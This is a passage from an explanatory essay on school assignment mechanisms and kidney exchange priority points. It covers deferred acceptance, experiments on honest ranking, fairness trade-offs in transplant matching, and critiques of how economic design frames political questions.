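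At a public hearing in June 2005, one parent said they had gone through the selection process 12 times with four children. The parent had to tell callers, "don't make your first choice your first choice", and had never listed the Timilty, because families who listed it and didn't get in often ended up with a school they hadn't chosen. The leader of the West Zone Parents Group asked the committee to keep the algorithm and give parents more resources to make an informed choice. The theorem predicts that strategic families would take this position, but someone who sincerely wanted to help uninformed parents would take it too.

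In July, the committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance. A community task force had earlier recommended top trading cycles, but Payzant worried about letting families trade priorities they had received because a sibling attended a particular school. Even under deferred acceptance, some families misreport their preferences.

### Where the Boston mechanism survives

The Boston mechanism remains widely used, according to Gonczarowski and colleagues, especially in school systems that economists or computer scientists didn't design. It is easy to explain, and some small municipalities run it by hand in a spreadsheet. It also lets officials announce that a high share of students got their first choice, even when many families avoided ranking their favorite school first.

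*Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) lists college admissions in China and public schools in Charlotte, Beijing and Barcelona as using the mechanism or a variant. The studies behind this list date from 2009 to 2020, and some describe even older rules, such as Beijing's 1999 system. Districts may have changed their rules since, as New Haven did.

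## What strategy-proof school assignment does not prevent

Once Boston adopted deferred acceptance, officials could safely tell parents to list schools in the order they liked them. Economists had proved that under this system a false list can never get a student into a school they like better, though it can get them into one they like less.

The proof that an assignment method is strategy-proof doesn't guarantee that parents will follow advice to rank schools in their true order of preference. It also assumes that families can list as many schools as they like. And it covers only the lists families submit, so a family can still change its address to gain priority, and a school can still hide seats.

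### How often people rank honestly

Researchers can't see families' true preferences in admissions records, but in a laboratory they can set participants' preferences by paying them more for a place at some schools than at others. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports the first such experiment with parents. Participants in earlier experiments were almost always university students.

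The experiment included 324 parents from the area around Colchester, England, and 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for 18 seats at seven schools. Participants earned £55 for a place at their top school, £40 for their second and £2 for their last. They ranked the schools only once. Beforehand, they learned how the algorithm worked, how many people had higher priority than they did at each school, and how many others had that school as their top choice.

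Only 26 percent of parents ranked the schools honestly under deferred acceptance. Students who could earn the same amounts also ranked honestly at that rate. Most parents seem to have understood the rules, since 88 percent passed a quiz on them. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to rank honestly.

The 26 percent figure overstates the problem because it counts a list as dishonest if even one of the seven schools is out of place. Participants often moved a school down because they thought it was out of reach, and if they were right, this did not affect their assignment. As the proof guarantees, no parent got a better school than an honest list would have gotten them. Only 13 percent got a worse one, though these parents dropped an average of 2.4 places in their own ranking.

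In the experiments Freer and colleagues cite, the share of participants who report their preferences honestly under deferred acceptance ranges from 16 percent to more than 90 percent. Chen and Sönmez's 2006 experiment, which set the pattern for much of this research, found between 55 and 72 percent. The studies differ in how many schools participants rank and what they know about the competition, so a district cannot use these rates to predict how many of its own families will be honest. However, participants consistently misreport more under the Boston mechanism.

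People also misreport when much more is at stake. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes the American system that matches medical graduates with their first hospital jobs. The system uses a version of deferred acceptance and prominently advises applicants to rank jobs honestly, yet 17 percent said in a survey that they hadn't. In a paid experiment using the same algorithm, 23 percent of medical students who had recently been through the match submitted false lists.

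Some university applicants in Israel and Hungary ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, even though the scholarship was worth thousands of euros. Such a ranking is hard to explain by any real preference. But the mistake makes no difference if the applicant had no chance of the scholarship.

### Why honesty isn't obviously the best policy

Applicants may have good reason to distrust official advice. Li points out that the medical match once falsely told applicants that honesty was their best strategy under its earlier algorithm. But Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, found that telling participants their best strategy made them more honest under deferred acceptance and produced more stable assignments.

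Another approach is to choose a mechanism in which people can see for themselves that honesty is best. Li (2015), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, gives a test that compares the results still possible at the first point where an honest participant and a dishonest one would act differently. The mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if the worst result that could follow from honesty is at least as good as the best that could follow from dishonesty.

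Deferred acceptance fails this test. Suppose Cal prefers school Y to X and X to Z, and doesn't have top priority at X or Y. If Cal ranks the schools honestly, the worst possible result is Z. If Cal ranks X first and Y second, the best possible result is Y, which Cal could still get after a rejection from X. Cal prefers Y to Z, so lying might seem to help. To see that it can't, Cal has to compare the two rankings under every combination of lists that other families might submit.

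Letting people choose in turn passes the test. In a random serial dictatorship, a lottery sets the order, and each person takes their favourite of whatever is left. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* explains that each person moves only once and chooses from a set that is already fixed. If Cal's turn comes when X and Z are left, Cal can take X.

In another version of the same lottery, everyone submits a ranking in advance, and a computer goes through people in order and gives each one their highest-ranked item still available. Ranking honestly is still the best strategy, but no longer obviously so in Li's sense.

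Li compared the two versions, submitting lists and choosing in turn, in an experiment with 144 students in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of one version for four cash prizes worth between nothing and $1.25. Everyone could see the prizes' values, so an honest list just put them in order of value, but 29 percent of lists contained errors. With lists, 36.1 percent of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had played their best strategy, compared with 7.2 percent when people chose in turn. Some participants may not have tried very hard for such small prizes, but the prizes were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. Practice helped somewhat, as the figure for lists fell from 43.3 percent in the first five rounds to 28.9 percent in the last five, but families usually apply only once or twice.

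Choosing in turn can't simply replace deferred acceptance, because it ranks students in one order for all schools. A district couldn't give a child priority at a sibling's school or a nearby one. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can always produce stable assignments.

Li proves a similar result for top trading cycles with three or more people. Suppose Amy, Bo and Cy each own an object and prefer both of the others' objects to their own. Amy is the first to make a real choice, and she likes Bo's object best and Cy's second. If she honestly asks for Bo's, Bo and Cy might trade with each other and leave her with her own. If she asks for Cy's instead, she might get it. The best result from lying is therefore better than the worst result from honesty, and the same argument applies to whoever chooses first.

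Some strategy-proof mechanisms also work better than others in practice. In an experiment in *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* (Schmelzer, 2018), random serial dictatorship outperformed top trading cycles, although both are strategy-proof and should in theory give optimal results.

Even applicants who want to rank honestly can find it difficult. Hakimov and Khanna (2025), in *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, study applicants who must rank combinations of institution, subject and tuition fee. They favour letting people choose in sequence when ranking is a burden.

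### Swapping seats and adjusting deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance can assign two students to schools when each would prefer the other's. A court in Amsterdam ruled in 2015 that students there may not swap places afterwards. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) quotes two of the court's reasons. The first is that a student with a bad lottery number could use a swap to get ahead of someone with a better one. The second is that swaps would give families a reason to misreport their preferences, because they could list a popular school they didn't want and trade the seat for one they did.

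Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which Onur Kesten proposed in 2010, makes such improvements inside the algorithm. In the earlier example with schools Ash, Birch and Cedar, student 3's application to Ash set off a chain of rejections in which students 1 and 2 lost their first choices, but student 3 still ended up at Cedar.

Under Kesten's mechanism, students state in advance whether they would waive their priority in such cases. The mechanism runs deferred acceptance and identifies applications that led a school to reject another student before the school rejected the applicant too. Among those applicants who consented, it finds the one rejected last, deletes that school from the student's list and runs deferred acceptance again. It repeats this until no such applications from consenting students remain. In the example, the mechanism deletes Ash from student 3's list. Student 1 then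 gets Birch and student 2 gets Ash, while student 3 still gets Cedar.

Cerrone and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4,300 New York eighth-graders in 2006–07 could have gone to a school they preferred without making anyone else worse off. The education ministry in Flanders, Belgium, took the first steps towards adopting the mechanism in 2019.

The adjusted mechanism isn't strategy-proof, but gaming it takes some ingenuity. In one market that Cerrone and colleagues tested, honest lists give one student (call her Gia) her third choice and another (Hal) a seat at Gia's second choice. Gia can do better by swapping her third and fifth choices. She then applies to her fifth choice and pushes out another student, who goes on to displace Hal from Gia's second choice. Hal's application there has now blocked Gia without getting Hal a seat. If Hal has agreed to the waiver, the mechanism deletes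 that application, and Gia gets her second choice.

To plan this, Gia would need to know everyone's preferences and priorities. Participants in the experiment had this information. They played 20 rounds in groups of five, with five schools that had one seat each, and received no advice on how to rank the schools. The table shows the percentage of lists that fully matched the participant's true preferences.

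| Market | Deferred acceptance | Adjusted version with consent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could gain by lying under either mechanism | 43.9 | 70.9 |
| Some could gain under the adjusted version; no wasted applications to delete | 54.7 | 70.3 |
| Some could gain under the adjusted version; three students made wasted applications | 55.0 | 64.4 |

People were more honest under the mechanism that didn't guarantee honesty was the best strategy. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that it was so hard to game that people told the truth instead. Participants who benefited most from the adjustment also tended to be more honest. In the first market, the researchers also tested a compulsory waiver. Honesty fell to 62.2 percent, but 80 percent of assignments were Pareto efficient, compared with 44 percent when the waiver was optional and 6 percent under deferred acceptance.

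Parents in Colchester didn't behave this way when Freer and colleagues tested the adjusted version with compulsory waivers. Only 29 percent were honest, statistically indistinguishable from the 26 percent under deferred acceptance. Lying left 27 percent of parents with a worse school, about twice the share under deferred acceptance. Nobody gained from lying, although some could have. Only 2.6 percent of assignments were efficient.

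Low honesty seems to account for much of this shortfall. In a simulation, Freer and colleagues replaced some of the submitted lists with honest ones. A third of assignments were efficient when 70 percent of lists were honest, and 72 percent were efficient when 90 percent of lists were honest. The two experiments also differed in the number of schools, the information participants had and the number of rounds. Parents normally apply once and know only roughly how popular each school is, so the Colchester experiment is closer to what a district would face. A district shouldn't count on the adjusted version to make families more honest.

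### Short lists and wrong beliefs

Many districts limit how many schools a family can list. Oakland, California, allows six, according to *Not Another School Resource Map* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2022). A limit gives families a reason to rank strategically even under deferred acceptance, because each school they are unlikely to get into takes up a spot on the list that could have gone to a safer one.

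A hypothetical family values the Elm school at 10, Fir at 7 and Oak at 4. Its child has a 10 percent chance of getting into Elm, an independent 50 percent chance of getting into Fir, and a guaranteed place at Oak. If the family can list all three, its expected value is (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 0.5 × 7) + (0.45 × 4) = 5.95. The table compares two such families when the district allows only two choices. One would have no school if both choices failed, and the other could send its child to a private school worth 4 after fees.

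| List | No fallback | Private school worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Elm, Fir | 4.15 | 5.95 |
| Elm, Oak | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Fir, Oak | 5.50 | 5.50 |

The family without a fallback should leave its favourite school off its list. The family with the private school option can list its true top two and do as well as it would without a limit, because the private school replaces the missing third choice. In New Haven, the gap between students with and without outside options disappeared after the city adopted deferred acceptance, but a tight limit on list length could bring it back.

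A limit also makes misjudging the chances of admission more harmful. Suppose the family without a fallback thinks it has a 50 percent chance at Elm and an 80 percent chance at Fir. Listing those two would then seem best, with an expected value of 7.8. The actual expected value is 4.15, and the child has a 45 percent chance of ending up with no school. If the list had room for all three schools, the same overconfidence would do no harm, because the family could add Oak at the bottom.

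A family that underestimates its chances can do worse even when there is no limit on how many schools it can rank. If the family thinks Elm is impossible and leaves it out, its expected value falls from 5.95 to 5.5. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman surveyed real families and found that they were often wrong about their chances, though in a system that rewarded strategic rankings.

Before families can rank schools, they also need to know which ones would suit their child. Oakland offers an online map with statistics on each school. Robertson and colleagues interviewed ten parents who had low incomes or were people of colour, along with four people who had helped families apply. They found that personal help from someone the family trusted was more useful than online dashboards, which tend to be impersonal and built on assumptions about what parents should care about. Families can't list schools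 they have never heard of, so the study, though small, points to an inequality that no assignment algorithm can correct.

### Addresses and hidden seats

Deferred acceptance treats priorities as given, so a family can gain by changing its priority even when changing its list would not help. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Cal, when everyone lists schools honestly, Ben gets Y and Cal gets Z because Ben has priority over Cal at Y. No false list can help Cal. But if Cal's family rents a flat next to Y, or claims to live there, and Cal moves ahead of Ben in Y's priority order, Cal gets Y and Ben gets Z.

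This matters most where priority depends heavily on distance. Oakland gives priority to children who live near a school, and its most popular schools admit very few students from other neighbourhoods. The district has also tried giving priority at three of these schools to applicants from areas where most families are low-income and Black or Latino, a rule with the opposite aim that also relies on the address a family gives. The students who lived outside Berkeley but unofficially attended its high schools show that some families will bend residence rules for a school, but this doesn't establish how many do so to gain priority within a district.

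Schools can also act strategically if they rank their own applicants. In another invented example, school M has two seats and prefers Ida, then Jon, then Kim. School N has one seat and prefers Kim, then Ida, then Jon. Ida's first choice is N, while Jon and Kim both want M. If everyone is honest, all three students get their first choice, and M admits Jon and Kim.

Now suppose M tells the district it has only one seat. M holds Jon and rejects Kim, who applies to N and displaces Ida. Ida then applies to M and displaces Jon. N rejects Jon, who is left without a place. After the official assignment, M offers Jon the seat it hid. M now has Ida and Jon, the two students it wanted most. Ida and Kim have both dropped to their second choice, and neither could have prevented it by submitting a different list. To detect this, the district would have to compare the number of seats each school declares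 with the number of students it later enrols.

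## What a kidney exchange maximises and whom it leaves out

Even if every hospital enrolled all its pairs and reported honestly, a kidney exchange would still leave some patients waiting, and its objective function would help determine which ones. In the American pilot programme, the weight of a single transplant t in that function has the form

w(t) = 100 + b₁z₁(t) + b₂z₂(t) + …

Here zₖ(t) equals 1 if the transplant has feature k, such as a patient under 18, and 0 if it doesn't, and bₖ is the number of points for that feature. A committee chooses the features and the points. The software weighs all points equally, so the 100 extra points for treating a child count as much as another patient's whole transplant.

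### Points in the American pilot programme

In 2013, Stewart and colleagues listed 200 points for a zero mismatch alongside the pilot's bonuses for highly sensitised patients and same-hospital matches. A zero mismatch means the donor has none of the main tissue markers that the patient lacks. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) sets out the points that took effect on 24 October 2019. *Policies* (2025), a list of rule changes from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, shows later changes to other kidney exchange rules but none to these points, so they appear to be still in force.

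| Feature of the transplant | Old points | Points since October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Any transplant | 100 | 100 |
| Zero mismatch | 200 | 10 |
| Patient's sensitisation (PRA) score | 125 at 80 or above | 5 at 20, 125 at 80, 300 at 90, 1,250 at 98, 2,000 at 100 |
| Donor and patient at the same hospital | 75 | 75 |
| Patient's blood type | None | O 100, B 50, A 25, AB 0 |
| Blood type of the patient's own donor | None | AB 500, A 250, B 100, O 0 |
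| Patient under 18 at registration | 100 | 100 |
| Patient once donated an organ | 150 | 150 |
| Earlier laboratory test showed an acceptable match | None | 75 |
| Each day since registration | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Patient's own donor gave a kidney but the patient got none | None | 1,000,000 |

Under the old points, a zero-mismatch transplant scored 300, as much as three ordinary transplants, while a transplant for a highly sensitised patient scored 225. The table therefore favoured closer tissue matches over transplants for people who could hardly match with anyone. Woodbury and Stewart's 2015 proposal for the new table, *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, describes rerunning the software on 136 past match runs. Removing the 200 points for a zero mismatch lost only three such matches. The proposal also cites research that found no significant benefit from these matches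 when the living donor and patient are unrelated. The committee kept 10 points as a tiebreaker.

Waiting time counts for very little and mostly breaks ties. A patient earns about 26 points for each year of waiting, so it takes almost four years to earn the 100 points that a child gets on registration. A patient with a score of 80 would need 73 more years in the programme to catch up with an otherwise identical patient whose score is 100.

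### Patients A, B, C and H

In an invented example, patients A, B and C (names, not blood types) can form a three-way cycle. A can also swap with patient H, who is highly sensitised and has no other possible partner. A gets a kidney either way, so the choice is between a transplant for H and transplants for both B and C.

As in the earlier example with pairs P and Q, the cycle produces three transplants and the swap produces two, so the cycle is chosen if every transplant counts equally. If H's transplant has a weight of w, the swap scores 1 + w, which beats the cycle's 3 only if w is greater than 2. Choosing the swap means one fewer transplant overall, because H gains a transplant and two other people miss out on one.

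The pilot's real points can replace these weights. Suppose that all four patients and their donors are type O, that only H is sensitised, and that the only other bonuses are those in the table.

| Rule | Cycle of A, B and C | Swap of A and H | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count transplants | 3 | 2 | Cycle |
| Old points, H's score at least 80 | 300 | 325 | Swap |
| Old points, with one zero mismatch in the cycle | 500 | 325 | Cycle |
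| Points since 2019, H's score 80 | 600 | 525 | Cycle |
| Points since 2019, H's score 98 | 600 | 1,650 | Swap |

The old bonus was just large enough to get H a kidney, and a single zero mismatch in the cycle would have cancelled it. The new table helps H much more at a score of 98 but less at 80. At 80, H gets the same 125 points for sensitisation as before, so anyone who looked only at that row of the points table would miss the loss. But every type O patient now gets 100 points for blood type, which raises the score of a three-way cycle more than that of a two-way swap, so H now needs a score of at least 90 to get a kidney.

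Spain's programme puts the number of transplants ahead of its other goals, so it would choose the cycle whatever weight it gave H.

### The price of fairness

The "price of fairness" is the share of total benefit that an exchange gives up by choosing a fairer solution. If u(M*) is the number of transplants in the largest solution and u(M_f) is the number in the fair one, then

price of fairness = (u(M*) − u(M_f)) / u(M*).

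In the example, the price of fairness is (3 − 2)/3, or one third. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) discusses why estimates of this price vary so much. Earlier researchers had shown that, without altruistic donors, it is at most 2/33, or about 6 percent, in a standard mathematical model of a large pool where most patients have many possible donors. McElfresh and Dickerson prove that adding altruistic donors to this model never raises that limit, and that the price falls to zero once there is more than one altruistic donor for every eight pairs.

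Real pools have far fewer possible exchanges, and the worst case loses many more transplants. Suppose an altruistic donor could either start a chain of 20 transplants or give to H, whose own donor can't help anyone else in the pool. A rule that always puts highly sensitised patients first would choose H and arrange one transplant instead of 20. Giving these patients extra weight carries a similar risk. Under the current points, if everyone is type O with a type O donor, a transplant for a patient with a score of 100 counts as much as 11 ordinary ones. If H is such a patient, the software could pass over a chain of ten transplants to reach H. The pilot doesn't limit chain length, so such a case is possible, though it would be rare.

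McElfresh and Dickerson propose a rule that limits the loss. Let s be the number of transplants for highly sensitised patients, r the number for everyone else, and Δ a threshold that policymakers choose. A solution's score is

- r + s − Δ if r exceeds s by more than Δ;
- 2s if r and s differ by at most Δ;
- r + s + Δ if s exceeds r by more than Δ.

The rule favours the sensitised patients when the two groups' totals are close, and maximises the total number of transplants when they are far apart. If several solutions tie in the middle range, it picks the one with the most transplants for everyone else. The rule reduces the total number of transplants by at most 2Δ.

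With Δ = 2, the cycle of A, B and C scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the swap with H scores 2, so H gets a kidney. But suppose the pool also contains ten unrelated swaps between easy pairs, which go ahead in either case. Choosing the cycle then gives r = 23 and s = 0, for a score of 21, while choosing the swap with H gives r = 21 and s = 1, for a score of 20. H now gets no kidney, although the conflict between H, B and C is the same. The rule protects the total very well, but it may do nothing for sensitised patients in pools where they get far fewer transplants than everyone else.

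### What fairness cost in real pools

McElfresh and Dickerson tested their hybrid rule on 314 real UNOS pools from 2010 to 2016, comparing it with a rule that guarantees highly sensitised patients a minimum share of the most transplants they could get. With the threshold set at a tenth of the largest total, the hybrid rule kept the loss below its guaranteed limit of 20 percent in every pool. But when proposed transplants were likely to fail, in the worst case it gave highly sensitised patients no transplants. The rule with a guaranteed share of 10 percent always gave these patients some transplants, but its worst-case loss grew steadily as failures became more common. These results are for the worst pool, and a typical pool would lose less.

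One failed link cancels a whole cycle. If each transplant has an independent chance p of going ahead, the cycle produces 3p³ transplants on average and the swap produces 2p². At p = 0.5 these are 0.375 and 0.5, so the swap with H is better even when every transplant counts equally. The cycle is better only if p is above two thirds. H benefits because H's exchange is shorter. But McElfresh and Dickerson found that fair solutions often need longer cycles and chains to reach sensitised patients, in which case failures increase the share of expected transplants given up for fairness.

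Woodbury and Stewart's reruns show how many matches the exchange would lose if the pilot's new sensitisation points were the only change. The table gives the number of matches over all 136 runs.

| Patient's sensitisation score | Old points | New sensitisation points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 229 | 211 |
| 1–79 | 352 | 357 |
| 80–89 | 117 | 98 |
| 90–98 | 105 | 104 |
| 99–100 | 53 | 74 |
| All | 856 | 844 |

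The most sensitised patients gained 21 matches, but total matches fell by 12, or 1.4 percent. Patients with scores from 80 to 89 lost more matches than any other group, probably because the old points had given them the same priority as patients with scores of 99 or 100. Children's match rate fell from 1.9 to 0.8 percent, but much of that drop came from one child whom the software had matched in four runs under the old points. The committee accepted the risk and asked for children's access to be monitored.

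Adding points for the patient's blood type raised the total number of matches from 856 to 862, and matches for type O patients from 342 to 367. Adding points for the paired donor's blood type instead raised the total to 858. A likely reason is that most matches earn some of these points, so the number of matches matters more relative to the old 200-point bonus.

The reruns count matches rather than transplants and treat each run separately, which could overstate the loss from helping H. Suppose B and C would each have an 80 percent chance of a kidney later if they missed out today, while H would have a 10 percent chance. Choosing the cycle now gives 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 expected transplants in the long run, and choosing the swap gives 2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.6. Woodbury and Stewart cite an unpublished simulation, by a group that included Ashlagi, in which matching hard-to-match pairs sooner produced more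 matches overall. If that holds in practice, some of the price of fairness comes from treating each run separately.

### Asking the public for weights

Committees usually set these weights, but researchers have also tried to learn them from the public. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) first asked 100 people recruited online which facts about a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney. Eighty said age should count, though the question had used age as an example. Fifty-three named behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, 44 named other aspects of general health, and 18 named dependents, such as young children.

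The researchers turned the three most popular answers into eight patient profiles. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problems. Another 289 people then chose between every pair of profiles. They picked the otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank 94 percent of the time that profile appeared, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission 6.4 percent of the time.

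To turn these choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each profile i a score pᵢ such that

probability that a person chooses i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The top profile scored 1 and the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81 percent of people would choose the top profile. The scores reflect how widely people share a preference, not how strong it is. If everyone slightly preferred the same patient, the model would give the other a score close to zero. A score of 0.236 therefore doesn't mean that people thought the patient's life was worth a quarter as much.

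Freedman and colleagues also never asked survey respondents whether two favoured patients should come before three others, so they used the scores only to choose among solutions with the largest number of transplants. Their algorithm would always choose the cycle of A, B and C over the swap with H.

Even as tiebreakers, the scores had a large effect. In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 61.7 percent of pairs found a match with or without the scores, but with them the top profile matched nearly twice as often as the bottom one. The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993 that kept the profiles in the same order. The results hardly changed, so the size of the scores mattered little beyond the order they produced. Similarly, Woodbury and Stewart found that giving the pilot's most sensitised patients 1,000, 2,000 or more than 10,000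 sensitisation points produced nearly the same matches. Points can only influence the choice between exchanges that are already possible, so increasing them beyond a certain size has no further effect.

Almost all of the effect in the simulations fell on pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, who are the hardest to match by blood type. Other pairs matched at high rates whatever their profile. The exchange already tends to leave out the hard-to-match patients, and a public ranking by age and drinking would mostly determine which of them wait even longer. Freedman and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange.

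### Letting people disagree

A single set of scores hides disagreement, since some people in the survey preferred profiles that most others ranked low. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same answers to estimate how preferences vary across the population. The value of giving a kidney to a patient is

U = β₁(young) + β₂(rarely drinks) + β₃(no cancer) + ε,

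where each bracket is 1 or 0, the β values vary between people according to a normal distribution, and ε is random error. Each time a pair joins the exchange, the algorithm draws a new set of β values and uses them to rank the patients who could receive that pair's kidney. The values represent a random member of the surveyed population, not the actual donor.

Freedman measured success by where each recipient's profile came in the ranking drawn for that kidney, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The new method's median result over 50 simulations was 3.24, compared with 3.66 for the single set of scores and 4.06 for equal weights. All three methods matched about 62 percent of patients. The comparison favours the new method because it chooses matches using the same rankings used to judge the result. A more meaningful difference is that the single scores almost always matched patients with the top profile,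 while the random draws sometimes put other patients first. The draws give minority opinions some influence, but they can also give identical patients different priority.

### What twenty interviews revealed

Both methods assume that people have settled preferences and weigh each fact about a patient consistently. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans from the general public and asked them to explain their choices between patients. Ten used thresholds or otherwise gave a fact more weight in some ranges than in others. Several cared about time on the waiting list mainly once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A formula that adds the same number of points for each year of waiting would misrepresent their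 preferences.

People also gave different reasons for considering the same fact. Some cared about past drinking because it might predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney, while others wanted to hold the patient responsible for it. Learning that the patient had since completed addiction treatment might change the first group's minds but not the second's, yet a survey that recorded only their choices could give drinking the same weight for both groups. People also treated dependents differently. Some considered only whether a patient had any, while others cared only if the children were young.

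Four participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six said they were unsure about their judgments. Participants split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on the two comparisons that everyone saw. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of these views are, and Keswani and colleagues chose the two shared comparisons because earlier participants had found them difficult. The interviews also don't show how many matches a better model would change. Freedman and colleagues' results suggest that errors in the size of a weight often wouldn't matter, but a threshold or a change of mind can reverse the order of two patients.

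### Which values the pilot left out, and who decided

OPTN's *Proposal for a National Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) Pilot Program* described the pilot as a way to maximise the number of living-donor transplants. The original points, which date from 2006, already favoured children, past donors and sensitised patients, sometimes even when this meant losing a transplant. The old points table didn't fully reflect how hard some pairs are to match.

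It also had no remedy for a patient whose donor gave a kidney but who never received one. The new table gives such a patient a million points, and any chain that reaches the patient must end there, even if it could have continued. The patient can also refuse an offer without losing priority. For these patients, the programme puts keeping its promise far ahead of maximising the number of transplants. When the new points took effect, UNOS noted that no patient in the pilot had ever been in this position.

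Better points did little to reduce the inequality between patients. Woodbury and Stewart divided pairs into 86 types and calculated the standard deviation of their match rates. A standard deviation of zero would mean that every type had the same chance of matching. It was 7.41 when every match had equal weight, 7.02 under the old points and 6.89 under a version close to the new ones. Even with the new sensitisation points, patients with a score of 100 matched in only 0.4 percent of the match runs they appeared in, up from 0.2 percent. The aim of maximising transplants therefore explains only a small part of why these patients wait. Most of the time, the pool contains no exchange that would help them, so changing the weights makes no difference.

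Transplant professionals made most of the decisions. A working group surveyed 1,350 of them and received 543 responses, and its subcommittee designed the new points with advisers from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The public had two months to comment on the points in 2015. The OPTN's board approved them that December, but the software kept using the old points table for almost four more years. According to OPTN (2023), the working group could change the pilot's separate operating guidelines without public comment, and they went through ten revisions before the OPTN dropped them in 2021. HRSA's *A Year in Review* reports that in 2025 the OPTN got an elected board separate from the contractor running the system.

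The subcommittee also considered software that would look beyond the current run, estimate each match's chance of success and learn its weights from data to serve goals that the committee set. This software might have produced more transplants, but the subcommittee put it off, partly because it needed more time to weigh the benefits and drawbacks, and partly because nobody had yet worked out how to explain the system's way of prioritising patients in a written policy.

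## What school assignment leaves out when it maximises stated preferences

School districts rely on families' rankings, whereas a kidney exchange committee has to decide how many points to give a child or a highly sensitised patient. The assignment algorithm for schools tries to place each child as high on their own list as priorities and seats allow. If a district wants something that families' lists don't produce, such as socially mixed schools, it has to build that into the priorities or the choice of schools it offers.

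### The normative gap

In 1974 a federal court found that Boston had deliberately segregated its schools and ordered the city to bus children between neighbourhoods, which led to years of conflict. In 1999 the School Committee voted to stop using race in assignments, but people were still arguing about who should get into the good schools when economists began advising the district in 2003.

*The normative gap* (Hitzig, 2019) uses Boston as a case study of how economists turned a conflict over race and the distribution of good schools into a technical problem with three requirements: stability, efficiency and strategy-proofness. None of the three refers to race, income or school quality.

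Hitzig then borrows political philosophy's distinction between ideal theory, which describes what justice would require in a society with fair background conditions, and non-ideal theory, which deals with what to do in a society without them. The economists' three requirements fit the ideal case. Stability protects children's priorities, which is fair if the priorities are fair. Efficiency gives families what they ask for, which makes sense if they all had a similar chance to learn about the schools and get to them. In a city with a history of segregation, neither condition is safe to assume. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, summarise Hitzig as claiming that matching algorithms assume one particular principle of justice, equality of opportunity, which the community may not share. Hitzig calls the distance between policymakers' goals and the objectives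 of the economic design a "normative gap".

Economic models can shape the world they are supposed to describe, an effect sociologists call "performativity". Once a district adopts the algorithm, a parent can complain that the district ignored their child's priority, because the definition of stability covers that complaint, but a parent who thinks the priorities themselves are unfair will hear that the software worked correctly. Hitzig concludes that mechanism design can make a policy harder to criticise on moral grounds, and can serve as a "technology of depoliticization".

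### What Boston's officials wanted

The gap looks small if we compare the 2005 reform with what officials said at the time. Superintendent Payzant defended strategy-proofness as a matter of fairness, so it was a goal for officials as well as economists. He also objected on moral grounds to letting families trade sibling priority.

But a fair contest for seats doesn't determine who lives near good schools or how many good schools there are. Boston returned to those questions in 2012 and 2013, when it replaced its three large choice zones with the Home-Based Plan. *The Ethics of Pandering in Boston Public Schools' School Assignment Plan* (Levinson, 2015) describes how the plan gives each family a "basket" of 10 to 18 schools to rank. The basket includes every school within a mile of home. If too few of these have good test scores, the district adds the nearest schools that do, so every basket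 has at least four schools from the top half of the city.

The new plan's rules explicitly included a goal about access to good schools, and the city adopted it eight years after the supposedly depoliticising reform. So the algorithm didn't end Boston's political argument. Hitzig's worry that technical design can hide a political choice fits the history of the city's walk zones much better.

### Boston's walk zones and the order of seats

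When Boston stopped using race in school assignment, it also limited the priority for children within walking distance to half the seats at most schools. This was a compromise between parents who wanted neighbourhood schools and parents who wanted more choice across the city. The written policy didn't settle whether the software should fill the reserved half or the open half first.

For example, a hypothetical school might have four seats, two of them reserved for neighbourhood children, and eight applicants with lottery numbers from 1 (best) to 8. Only the applicants with odd numbers live in the neighbourhood.

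| Rule | Lottery numbers admitted | Neighbourhood children |
|---|---|---|
| No priority for the neighbourhood | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| Two reserved seats, filled first | 1 and 3, then 2 and 4 | 2 |
| Two reserved seats, filled last | 1 and 2, then 3 and 5 | 3 |
| Neighbourhood priority at all four seats | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 |

If the school fills the reserved seats first, they go to children 1 and 3, who would have won seats anyway. The remaining neighbourhood children, 5 and 7, have worse lottery numbers than children 2 and 4, who take the open seats. The school admits the same four children as it would with no reservation. If it fills the open seats first, children 1 and 2 take those, and the reserved seats go to children 3 and 5. Child 3 would have won a seat anyway, but child 5 gets in only because of the reservation.

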